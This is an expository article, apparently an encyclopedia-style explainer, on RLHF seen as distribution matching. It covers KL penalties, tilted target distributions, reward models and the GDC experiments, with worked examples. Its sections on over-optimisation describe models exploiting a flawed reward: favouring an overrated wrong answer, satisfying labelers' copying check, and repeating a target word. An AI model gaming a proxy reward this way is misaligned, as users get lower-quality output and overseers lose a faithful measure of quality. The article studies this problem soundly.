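# Distribution matching and reward maximisation in language-model fine-tuning

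## Background: models as distributions, rewards and divergences

Fine-tuning further trains a model of general text so that it answers questions, follows instructions or avoids offensive language. This process can be described as reward maximisation or as distribution matching. Reward maximisation adjusts the model so that its responses earn the highest possible average score. Distribution matching specifies a probability distribution over responses that gives desirable ones more weight, then adjusts the model until its responses follow that distribution.

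Distribution matching and reward maximisation overlap more than they appear to. The best-known fine-tuning method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raises a score while penalising departures from the original model. Under that penalty, the best possible model is a reweighted version of the original, called the tilted distribution. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, concludes that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching. This section defines the terms needed to explain why, and what follows for the variety and quality of a model's responses.

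### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y gives the probability of the response as a whole:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Suppose a response has three tokens, the last of which marks the end. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.65, each given what precedes it, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.26. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one.

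Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat a language model as a probability distribution over complete sequences, ignoring individual tokens. This simplification loses little because RLHF normally scores the whole response. In reinforcement learning, the same distribution is called a "policy", a rule that gives each available action a probability, and a complete response counts as one action.

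It is easy to draw a response from this distribution and to compute the probability of any given response, but there are far too many responses to list. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and had the model continue a text by 24 tokens, which gives roughly 10¹¹³ possible continuations. Any quantity that involves a sum over all responses therefore has to be estimated from samples or simplified algebraically to avoid the sum.

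The base model, π0, is the distribution before the fine-tuning in question, and π is the model being trained. Many researchers use "base" more narrowly, for a model that has only had its initial training on web text. In RLHF, π0 has usually already been fine-tuned once, and researchers often call it the reference model.

### From demonstrations and comparisons to a score

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides standard RLHF into four stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference data generation, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

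Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses to a set of prompts. People (or, increasingly, other models) supply the responses, and training raises their probability token by token. The loss is the sum of −log π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the response, the same next-token loss as in the original training on web text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that in practice developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

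A demonstration gives the model one specific response to copy. A comparison shows which of several responses is better, and so also what to avoid. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also lists scalar ratings, critiques and free-form comments as kinds of feedback. Comparisons became the usual choice partly because people find it hard to score responses consistently. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that labelers struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, while tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

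A reward model turns the comparisons into a score. It is typically a language model whose output layer gives way to one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(labeler prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The difference between two scores is thus the log odds of the preference. Under this model, the labeler is equally likely to pick either response when the scores are equal, and picks the higher-scoring one with probability 73% when it leads by 1 and 88% when it leads by 2. The training loss for each recorded choice is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1, so training pushes the scores towards the order that labelers gave.

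One can motivate the formula by assuming that each labeler perceives each response's score plus some random Gumbel-distributed noise and picks the response that comes out higher. This assumption about people can fail. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* calls the Bradley–Terry model "correctly specified" when the true preference probabilities in the population have this form. If most people prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, because scores always put responses in a single order.

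The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all predictions unchanged, so the zero point of a reward is arbitrary, and developers set it afterwards.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports hiring about 40 contractors as labelers. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model was trained on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts without human labels. Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Those whose choices went into the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward model therefore learns a blend of what a particular group of people tends to choose, which may differ from what the developers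 wanted to measure.

The proxy reward, r, is the score used in training. The true utility, v, is the quality that the score is meant to measure, and nobody observes it directly. The summarisation models of Ziegler and colleagues show how the two can differ. These models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and labelers significantly preferred the results to summaries written by people. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but the researchers also suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the models had learned to satisfy that check.

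### Reinforcement learning and its two objectives

Reinforcement learning raises the score by trial. The trainer draws prompts from a dataset, generates responses with the current model, scores them with the reward model and changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Then the loop repeats with the updated model. In its plain form the objective is the expected proxy reward, which for a single prompt (left out of the notation from now on) reads:

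maximise E_π[r] = Σ π(y)·r(y), summing over all responses y

The sum runs over far too many responses to compute, but its gradient has a form that samples can estimate. Since ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y), it follows that

∇E_π[r] = E_π[r(y)·∇log π(y)]

The trainer needs only the scores of sampled responses and, for each, the direction in parameter space that makes it more probable. Lambert describes the usual refinement of subtracting a baseline from every score, such as the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Training then makes responses that score above the baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. Many algorithms add safeguards. For example, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which both Ziegler's team and the InstructGPT team used, limits how far a single update can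 shift the probabilities.

The second objective subtracts a cost for moving away from the base model:

maximise E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π0)

KL(π‖π0) measures how far π has moved from π0, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. In practice the penalty can be part of the score. Ziegler and colleagues trained on r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π0(y)), which lowers the score of a response that has become more probable than it was under π0 and raises the score of one that has become less probable, in proportion to the logarithm of the probability ratio.

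Both objectives are in current use. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still include the penalty. The penalty has become less common where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and many developers of reasoning models omit it.

### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions, P and Q, over the same outcomes:

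KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)·log(P(y)/Q(y))

In words, draw outcomes from P and average the logarithm of how much more probable P makes them than Q does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The proof takes one line, because log z is never more than z − 1:

−KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)·log(Q(y)/P(y)) ≤ Σ P(y)·(Q(y)/P(y) − 1) ≤ 0

If P gives any probability to an outcome that Q rules out, the divergence is infinite.

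People often call KL divergence a distance, but the order of the arguments matters. Suppose that the target distribution, p*, gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, while the model, π, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

KL(π‖p*) = 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

KL(p*‖π) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

The reverse KL, KL(π‖p*), averages over samples from the model, while the forward KL, KL(p*‖π), averages over samples from the target. As the probability of the second outcome under π shrinks towards zero, the reverse KL levels off at log 2, about 0.69, but the forward KL grows without limit.

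Supervised fine-tuning is a case of forward KL, as Korbak and colleagues point out. The forward KL splits into two parts:

KL(p*‖π) = E_p*[log p*(y)] − E_p*[log π(y)]

The first part does not depend on the model, so reducing the divergence means raising the average log probability of responses drawn from the target. When the target is the distribution of demonstrations, this is the same as minimising the supervised fine-tuning loss. The penalty KL(π‖π0) instead averages over the model's own responses, so Lambert calls it the reverse KL to the reference model. It compares π with its starting point, though, which can be quite different from a target distribution.

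### One prompt with four responses

To illustrate these quantities, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. A is an unhelpful reply, B and C are good answers in different words, and D is a rare response that the reward model scores far too highly, perhaps a long, confident answer that is wrong.

| Response | Description | Base probability π0 | Proxy reward r | True utility v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
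| A | unhelpful | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | good | 0.26 | 1 | 1 |
| C | good | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| D | rare, overrated | 0.01 | 2 | 0 |

The base model's expected proxy reward is 0.26 × 1 + 0.13 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.41, and its expected true utility is 0.26 + 0.13 = 0.39. These are close, so anyone who judged the reward model by its average score on the base model's output would find little wrong with it.

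B and C are equally good and earn equal rewards, but the base model produces B twice as often as C. This difference could arise, for example, because B's phrasing was more common in the model's training text.

The error on D is large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, D's score implies that labelers would choose it over B 73% of the time, although D is worth no more than A. Such an error can go uncorrected because D is rare. If labelers see four responses drawn from the base model, the chance that D is among them is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, so the comparisons provide little information about it.

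Over-optimisation occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while true utility falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) attribute it to the reward model being an imperfect proxy and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose training moves the four probabilities to 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20. The unhelpful reply becomes less common, but so do both good answers, and D now appears in one response out of five. Expected proxy reward rises from 0.41 to 0.70, while expected true utility falls from 0.39 to 0.30. This over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. Lambert stresses that in over-optimisation the model really does get better at earning the proxy reward, and that the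 problem is what the reward measures.

Whether this change improves the penalised objective depends on β. The new distribution has a KL divergence of about 0.43 from the base model, mostly because the probability of D has grown twentyfold. With β = 1, the objective is 0.70 − 0.43 = 0.27, which is worse than the base model's 0.41 (the base model has no penalty). With β = 0.5, it is about 0.49, so the new model scores higher than the base model despite its lower true utility.

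## Two ways to state the goal: an expected score or a target distribution

Without the KL penalty, the training objective is just the expected reward, which does not depend on the base model π0. Training still starts from π0, but the best possible result is the same wherever it starts. Moving probability ε from one response to a higher-scoring one raises the expected reward by ε times the difference in score. The expected reward is therefore highest only when all the probability is on the highest-scoring responses.

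In the example with four responses, the optimal policy always answers D. Its expected proxy reward is 2, the highest possible, and its expected true utility is 0.

Suppose the developers notice the error and lower D's score to 0. B and C now share the top score of 1, and any division of the probability between them has an expected reward of 1. The objective doesn't determine the split, so it depends on the details of training. Training is unlikely to preserve the base model's two-to-one ratio. If each response has its own adjustable parameter, plain policy-gradient training at first raises B's parameter twice as fast as C's, because B is sampled twice as often, so B's lead grows.

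### Collapse in practice

Korbak and colleagues call this concentration on a few responses distribution collapse. They attribute it to treating a language model as a policy, which should choose the best action, when it is also a generative model, which should produce varied samples. They cite reports of collapse in translation, summarisation, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and code generation.

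In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) with a reward of 1 for any text that contained a chosen word and 0 for any other text. One of the words was "Paris", which appears in about 5 of every 10,000 texts from the base model. A single mention earns the full reward, but plain reward maximisation produced a model that mentions Paris as often as it can, with very little variety between samples, according to *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog post based on the paper by Korbak and colleagues. Training on "Vampire" had a similar effect. Many samples contained little except that word, and one such string appeared 1,576 times.

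Varied sentences that each mentioned the word once would get the same reward, but repetition is an easy way to make sure that the word appears. The training texts in these experiments were 25 tokens long. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 10% at every position, regardless of the preceding words, 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%, of texts contain at least one mention. At 20% per position, 99.6% do. The average reward therefore keeps rising as mentions become more frequent. To write the word exactly once, the model would have to track whether it had already appeared, and would get no extra reward for this.

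Korbak and colleagues distinguish collapse from poor exploration and a wrong reward, two other failures that can make collapse worse. Poor exploration means never sampling some of the good responses. D makes up 1% of the base model's output, so a trainer who draws 100 samples has a 37% chance of missing it, and training may then converge on B even though D has a higher score. Better exploration would fix this, but the optimum would still be a single response.

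Correcting the reward does not remove the problem either. Suppose every score equals the true utility, and C scores 1.01 while B scores 1. The optimum is now to answer C every time and never B, for a gain of 0.01. Korbak and colleagues would not want a model to produce only one response even if that response really were the best. Other researchers disagree, as a later section discusses.

### Three kinds of target

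The alternative to an expected score is to specify the distribution the model should have after training. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) describe targets for binary, scalar and distributional preferences. Each target p reweights the base model π0 and is the distribution closest to π0, as measured by KL(p‖π0), among those that meet some condition.

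**Binary filters.** Some preferences divide responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A developer might want a chatbot never to curse but otherwise to behave as before. Let b(y) = 1 if a response is acceptable and 0 if it is not. (The text of Korbak and colleagues accidentally swaps these two values in the curse-word example.) The target is

p*(y) = π0(y)·b(y)/Z, where Z = Σ π0(y)·b(y)

The normalising constant Z is the probability that the base model gives an acceptable response. If only B and C are acceptable, Z is 0.26 + 0.13 = 0.39, and the target gives B a probability of 0.26/0.39 = 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3. B is still twice as likely as C. Drawing responses from the base model and discarding the unacceptable ones gives samples from this target without any training. In this example, each accepted response takes an average of 1/0.39, or about 2.6, draws.

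To see why this is the closest distribution that meets the requirement, take any distribution q that produces only acceptable responses. On those responses π0(y) = Z·p*(y), so

KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖p*) − log Z

The last term is the same for every such q, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when q = p*. The minimum divergence in the example is −ln 0.39 = 0.94. Splitting the probability evenly between B and C gives 1.00, always answering B gives 1.35, and always answering C gives 2.04.

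The same formula gives the minimum divergence from the base model needed to meet a strict requirement. About 0.05% of the base model's texts contain "Paris", so the closest distribution in which every text contains the word has a divergence of −ln 0.0005, or about 7.6.

A mistake in the filter may do only limited damage. If b accepts B and C but also wrongly accepts D, D's probability in the target is 0.01/0.40, or 2.5%. Plain reward maximisation with the original scores raises that probability to 100%.

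**Exponential tilts.** A reward model gives scores instead of yes-or-no judgements. The usual way to turn these into a target is to multiply each base probability by an exponential of the score:

p*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

With β = 1, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by e, or about 2.7. A smaller β makes this factor larger. These weights define the tilted distribution, which is also the optimum of the penalised objective, as the next section proves. The table below compares it with the other distributions in the example, with the original scores as the reward.

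| | Base model | Highest expected reward | Filter (B and C only) | Tilt with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unhelpful | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| B, good | 0.26 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| C, good | 0.13 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| D, overrated | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Expected proxy reward | 0.41 | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Expected true utility | 0.39 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| KL from base model | 0 | 4.61 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

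The filter has the highest true utility here because the example gives it a correct judgement of every response, including D. The tilt uses the mistaken scores, so D becomes about four times as common as before but remains rare.

The tilted distribution is the closest to π0 among all distributions with the same expected reward. Taking logarithms in its definition and averaging over any distribution q gives

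KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖p*) + E_q[r]/β − log Z

If the expected reward is fixed, only the first term on the right can vary, and it is zero when q = p*. Like the tilt, the over-optimised distribution in the previous section (0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20) has an expected reward of 0.70. But its divergence from the base model is 0.43, almost three times the tilt's, and its true utility is 0.30, about half the tilt's.

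If the reward is b itself, 1 for B and C and 0 for A and D, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered one as β approaches 0. B and C have a combined probability of 63% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.2, and B is always twice as likely as C. At β = 0, the penalty disappears and any split between B and C is optimal again. Even a very weak penalty therefore determines how probability is divided among equally good responses, at least at the optimum.

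**Constraints on averages.** Other preferences concern the model's output as a whole. A developer may want half of all generated biographies to be about women, although no single biography can be half right in this sense. Khalifa and colleagues write such requirements with features φᵢ(y), which are numbers computed from each text, and a desired average μᵢ for each feature. Here φ is 1 for a text about a woman and 0 otherwise, and μ is 0.5. The closest distribution to π0 with the desired averages has the form

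p*(y) = π0(y)·exp(Σ λᵢ·φᵢ(y))/Z

where the coefficients λᵢ have whatever values make the averages come out right. The proof is the same as for the tilt, with Σ λᵢ·φᵢ(y) in place of r(y)/β. (If a constraint is absolute, such as 100% of texts, the formula reaches it only in the limit of infinite λ, and a filter does the job exactly.) If π0 gave every text the same probability, this target would be the most random distribution that satisfies the constraints, which is the maximum entropy principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957.

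With a single yes-or-no feature, λ is the log odds of the desired proportion minus the log odds of the proportion in the base model. In Khalifa and colleagues' example, 7.4% of the base model's biographies were about women. To reach 50%, λ must be ln(0.926/0.074) = 2.53, so the target multiplies the weight of every biography of a woman by about 12.5. The target does not change the relative probabilities of any two biographies of women, or of any two others. Its divergence from the base model is 0.65.

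A tilt and a constraint on averages thus have the same mathematical form. With a tilt, the developer chooses β, which determines the average reward. With a constraint, the developer chooses the average and solves for λ.

### Generation with Distributional Control

Khalifa and colleagues call their method Generation with Distributional Control, or GDC. It first expresses the preferences as a target distribution, using a filter if all the requirements are absolute and the exponential form otherwise. It then trains a model to reduce the forward KL from that target, using an algorithm described in a later section.

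When there are several features, they may overlap, and λ usually has to be found numerically. The researchers drew 20,000 texts from the base model and gave each a weight of exp(Σ λᵢ·φᵢ(y)). The weighted average of each feature over these texts estimates its average under the target. Without fine-tuning the model, the researchers then adjusted λ by gradient descent until the estimated averages were close to the desired ones.

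Korbak and colleagues see the main advantage of thinking in terms of targets as separating the choice of a target distribution from training the model to match it. The target can differ from what people want (specification error), or the trained model can fail to match the target (approximation error). These errors are harder to tell apart when the goal is only an expected reward, because that doesn't specify what distribution the model should have.

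**Absolute requirements.** The first experiments covered 17 tasks, each with a 0/1 requirement. Nine required the text to contain a particular word, four required at least one word from a list about kitchens, fantasy, politics or computers, and four required a classifier to label the text as very positive, positive, very negative or clickbait. Khalifa and colleagues compared GDC with three other methods. The first maximised the 0/1 reward with no penalty, the second was the KL-penalised method of Ziegler and colleagues, and the third maximised the expected value of GDC's unnormalised target, π0(y)·b(y), used as a reward.

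That last comparison isolates the difference between maximising and matching. In the four-response example, π0·b is 0.26 for B, 0.13 for C and 0 for the rest. A model that matches the proportions of these numbers answers B two thirds of the time, while a model that maximises their expected value answers B every time. In the task of writing very positive text, all 10,000 samples from the model that maximised π0·b were the same sentence: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" Maximising the 0/1 reward without a penalty produced strings such as "high quality performance high quality performance product".

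The penalised method obtained slightly more reward than GDC on average over the 17 tasks, but its samples were less varied, and in five tasks it often repeated whole texts. Two sentences made up 80% of its very positive samples. The penalised objective alone doesn't explain this. With a 0/1 reward, tilting multiplies the probability of every very positive text by the same factor, so each sentence should keep its original share of the very positive texts. It is very unlikely that two sentences made up anything like 80% of GPT-2's very positive texts. GDC aims for the same proportions, and each of its printed examples appeared only once. The repetition looks like approximation error, meaning that training did not reach the optimum of the penalised objective.

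GDC had the best diversity scores overall and came closest to the target. Some of this advantage may come from the set-up. The measure of closeness was the forward KL to GDC's target, which GDC reduces and the other methods do not. GDC also used batches of 2,048 texts, while the penalised method used 256. The penalised method adjusted β during training to aim for a divergence of about 6 from the base model. Meeting the requirement in full for "Paris" takes a divergence of 7.6, so the method could not have done this for such rare words while staying near 6.

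GDC did not fully meet the requirements either, even though its target does so by definition. To find out why, Khalifa and colleagues tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the roughly 4,600 that contained "amazing", set 500 aside for validation and trained GPT-2 on the rest. These texts are exact samples from the filter's target, so the test involves no reward or reinforcement learning. At the lowest validation loss, only 56% of the model's own texts contained the word. Further training raised this percentage but also raised the validation loss, which means the model was memorising its training texts. GDC's training algorithm is therefore not the only source of the difficulty. A larger model or more data might do better, since about 4,100 short texts is a small training set.

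For the second set of experiments, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Of the biographies the resulting model wrote, 7.4% were about women, compared with 18.6% of those on English Wikipedia, according to a 2015 study they cite. They then used GDC to change the proportions of women and of four groups of professions.

| Requirement | Goal | Before | After GDC |
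|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once: art | 40% | 10.0% | 31.6% |
| science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.3% |
| business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Only sports, half women | 100%, 50% | 17.5%, 7.4% | 92.9%, 31.9% |
| Only art, half women | 100%, 50% | 11.4%, 7.4% | 88.6%, 36.6% |
| Only business and politics, half women | 100%, 50% | 10.1%, 7.4% | 82.4%, 37.7% |
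| Only science, half women | 100%, 50% | 1.2%, 7.4% | 74.7%, 28.8% |

Every proportion moved towards its goal, but most of the increases fell well short. In the last four experiments, the rarer a profession was in the base model's output, the lower its final share. Some of the shortfall may come from the target itself, because the search for λ stopped once the squared error fell below 0.01, which for a single proportion allows an error of up to ten percentage points. The target for women could therefore have been as low as 40%, not far above the 36.7% reached.

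Writing preferences as a distribution does not avoid the problem of measuring the right thing, because the features are proxies as well. The researchers used the share of female pronouns in a biography to decide whether it was about a woman, and identified professions from word lists. The science list includes "student" and "historian", and the list for business and politics includes "queen". One sample describes an "american actress" and then uses "he". A model could therefore match its target exactly and still have the wrong proportions when a human reader counts them.

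### Can a reward express a proportion?

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) claims that constraints such as a 50% share of women "cannot be defined" in reward maximisation, because a reward applies to one text at a time. Korbak later softened this in his thesis to "cannot be easily defined".

The strong claim is right for a fixed reward with no penalty, because no such reward has exactly the balanced models as its optimal models. A balanced model gives some probability to at least one text about a woman and at least one about a man. If the model is optimal, both texts must have the top score, since otherwise moving probability away from the lower-scoring text would raise the expected score. But then a model that only produced the text about the man would also be optimal, and it is not balanced. In practice,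 giving texts about women a higher reward pushes their share towards 100%, giving them a lower reward pushes it towards zero, and giving both kinds the same reward leaves the share open.

Korbak mentions the workaround of rewarding the under-represented group and stopping training as soon as the proportions are equal. He calls it unprincipled and notes that it does not easily extend to several constraints. One proportion may reach its goal while another is still far away, leaving no good time to stop.

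The strong claim fails with a KL penalty. The closest balanced distribution is proportional to π0(y)·exp(λ·φ(y)). The same paper by Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proves that the optimum of a KL-penalised reward is a tilt, which has the same form with r(y)/β in the exponent. Setting r(y) = β·λ·φ(y) therefore makes the balanced target the optimum of the penalised objective. For the biographies with β = 1, this reward gives each text a fixed score that depends only on that text, 2.53 if it is about a woman and 0 otherwise.

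The penalty stops the share of biographies about women at 50%. A text's net score is its reward minus log(π(y)/π0(y)), so it falls as the text becomes more probable. When the share reaches 50%, each biography about a woman is 0.5/0.074 = 6.8 times as probable as before, and its net score is 2.53 − ln 6.8 = 0.62. Each of the other biographies is 0.54 times as probable as before, and its net score is 0 − ln 0.54, which is also 0.62. Shifting probability from either group to the other would then lower the objective.

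A weaker version of the claim holds even with the penalty. A reader can't tell from a reward of 2.53 alone that half the texts should be about women. Someone has to calculate the number from the base model's proportions, and it is right only for that model and that value of β. If 18.6% of the base model's biographies had been about women, as on Wikipedia, the same reward would have raised the share to 74%.

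## The equivalence between penalised reward and a target distribution

A reward of 2.53 for each biography about a woman leads to a balanced set of biographies because the KL penalty turns the reward into a target distribution. Every reward has such a target. For any model π and any β above zero,

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖p*)

where p*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z is the tilted distribution and Z = Σ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β). The left side is the penalised objective of RLHF. On the right side, only KL(π‖p*) depends on the model being trained, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the tilted distribution.

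### The proof

First write the penalty as an average over the model's responses, so that the whole objective is a single average:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) = E_π[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π0(y))]

Take out a factor of −β:

= −β·E_π[log(π(y)/π0(y)) − r(y)/β]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), subtracting it is the same as dividing by exp(r(y)/β) inside the first logarithm:

= −β·E_π[log(π(y)/(π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)))]

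By the definition of p*, the denominator equals Z·p*(y):

= −β·E_π[log(π(y)/(Z·p*(y)))]

Z is the same for every response, so it comes out of the average as a constant:

= β·log Z − β·E_π[log(π(y)/p*(y))] = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖p*)

Since KL(π‖p*) is zero when π = p* and positive otherwise, no model can score more than β·log Z, and p* is the only distribution that scores this much. The proof requires Z to be finite, which it is whenever the reward has an upper limit. Each prompt has its own Z and its own target, and the training objective averages over prompts.

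Korbak and colleagues state the result as a theorem in their 2022 distribution-matching paper. The theorem also covers smaller families of distributions, such as those a particular network can represent. Within any such family, the distribution with the highest penalised reward also has the lowest reverse KL to p*. The equivalence therefore holds even for a network that cannot represent p*.

The identity contains two KL divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty, KL(π‖π0), is zero when training begins and usually grows, while KL(π‖p*), the remaining divergence from the target, shrinks if training works. A trainer can estimate the penalty from samples, but estimating KL(π‖p*) also requires Z, a sum over all responses. Training does not require Z, because if the penalised reward rises by 0.1, KL(π‖p*) falls by 0.1/β whatever the value of Z.

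### Checking the identity on the four responses

In the example with responses A to D and β = 1, the weights π0(y)·exp(r(y)) are 0.600, 0.707, 0.353 and 0.074. Dividing them by their sum, Z = 1.734, gives target probabilities of 0.346, 0.408, 0.204 and 0.043. The highest possible score is log 1.734 = 0.550. The base model scores 0.410, so its divergence from the target, KL(π0‖p*), should be 0.550 − 0.410 = 0.140. Computing the divergence directly gives the same number.

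| Distribution | Expected proxy reward | KL from base model | Penalised reward | KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Over-optimised (0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20) | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| B and C only, two to one | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Always D | 2 | 4.61 | −2.61 | 3.16 |

The last two columns add up to 0.55 in every row, as the identity requires. They also show that a high penalised reward is different from high quality. A model that gives only the good answers B and C has a true utility of 1, but its penalised reward is far below the base model's. At β = 1, a one-point advantage in reward is too small to offset the penalty for eliminating A, which makes up 60% of the base model's responses.

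At the optimum, the net score r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π0(y)) is the same for every response and equals β·log Z. For A it is 0 − log(0.346/0.60) = 0.55, and for D it is 2 − log(0.043/0.01), also 0.55. This is why both kinds of biography had a net score of 0.62 once the share of women reached 50%.

### Why the policy gradient stays the same

The net score contains π(y), so it changes whenever the model's parameters change. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is fixed. When a reward R depends on the parameters, the gradient of its expected value has two terms:

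∇E_π[R(y)] = E_π[∇R(y)] + E_π[R(y)·∇log π(y)]

The second is the usual policy gradient. A trainer who used only that term would in general be following the wrong gradient. With the KL penalty, however, the only part of R that depends on the parameters is −β·log π(y), so the first term is

−β·E_π[∇log π(y)] = −β·Σ π(y)·∇π(y)/π(y) = −β·∇Σ π(y) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to one. A trainer can therefore treat the net score as a fixed number for each sampled response and use existing reinforcement-learning algorithms without correction. Korbak and colleagues point out that this cancellation is a special property of the KL penalty, and it fails for the score in forward-KL training.

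### The tilted distribution as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule combines a prior distribution with evidence to give a posterior distribution. In their Bayesian-inference paper, also from 2022, Korbak and colleagues read the tilted distribution in this way. The prior is the base model, and the evidence is the assumption that a response is "optimal". They represent optimality by a variable O that is 1 or 0, with

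P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β)

A probability cannot exceed one, so this definition requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting the highest reward from every score meets the requirement without changing the tilted distribution, because the change in Z cancels it. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | O = 1) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/P(O = 1)

which is the tilted distribution, with P(O = 1) as the normalising constant.

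The definition of O is natural for some rewards, though it can look arbitrary. Suppose r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and the target is the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive. The binary filters of the previous section are the extreme case, in which each text is acceptable with probability 1 or 0. For a reward model trained on comparisons, O doesn't obviously stand for any separate event. A later section covers the debate over how seriously to take the Bayesian reading.

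Variational inference is a standard way to approximate a posterior that is hard to compute. It chooses a distribution from a manageable family and adjusts it to raise a lower bound on the log probability of the evidence. Here the manageable family is the set of distributions that the network can represent. With β = 1, multiplying and dividing by π(y) inside the sum gives

log P(O = 1) = log Σ π(y)·exp(r(y))·π0(y)/π(y)

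The sum is an average over π. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log P(O = 1) ≥ E_π[log(exp(r(y))·π0(y)/π(y))] = E_π[r] − KL(π‖π0)

The right-hand side, known as the evidence lower bound, is the penalised objective. The two sides differ by KL(π‖p*), so raising the bound brings the model closer to the posterior. For the base model in the example, the difference is 0.14.

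In this derivation, the KL penalty follows from the decision to approximate a posterior, rather than being added separately to prevent collapse. Korbak and colleagues think this explains why RLHF can preserve the base model's fluency and variety.

The Bayesian reading also suggests ways to use the target without fine-tuning, such as rejection sampling. A developer draws responses from the base model and keeps each with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. The kept responses follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the example with β = 1, the developer keeps D every time, B and C 37% of the time and A 14% of the time, so each kept response takes an average of 4.3 draws. At β = 0.25 it takes about 58, and for long responses with a small β the number of draws can easily become impractical.

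In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use a more efficient approximation for agents, which are models that act over many steps, for example by navigating a shopping website. Their method is meant for models that outsiders can use but cannot retrain. It runs several attempts at a task in parallel, predicts the future reward of each with a separate, smaller model, and from time to time drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones. If the predictions are accurate, the results approach the tilted distribution as the number of attempts grows. In tests on shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting alone and, with enough attempts, a baseline that retrained a model with reinforcement learning. But the experiments kept only the best attempt, a step closer to reward maximisation, so the final output is not a typical sample from the tilted distribution.

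### From control theory to language models

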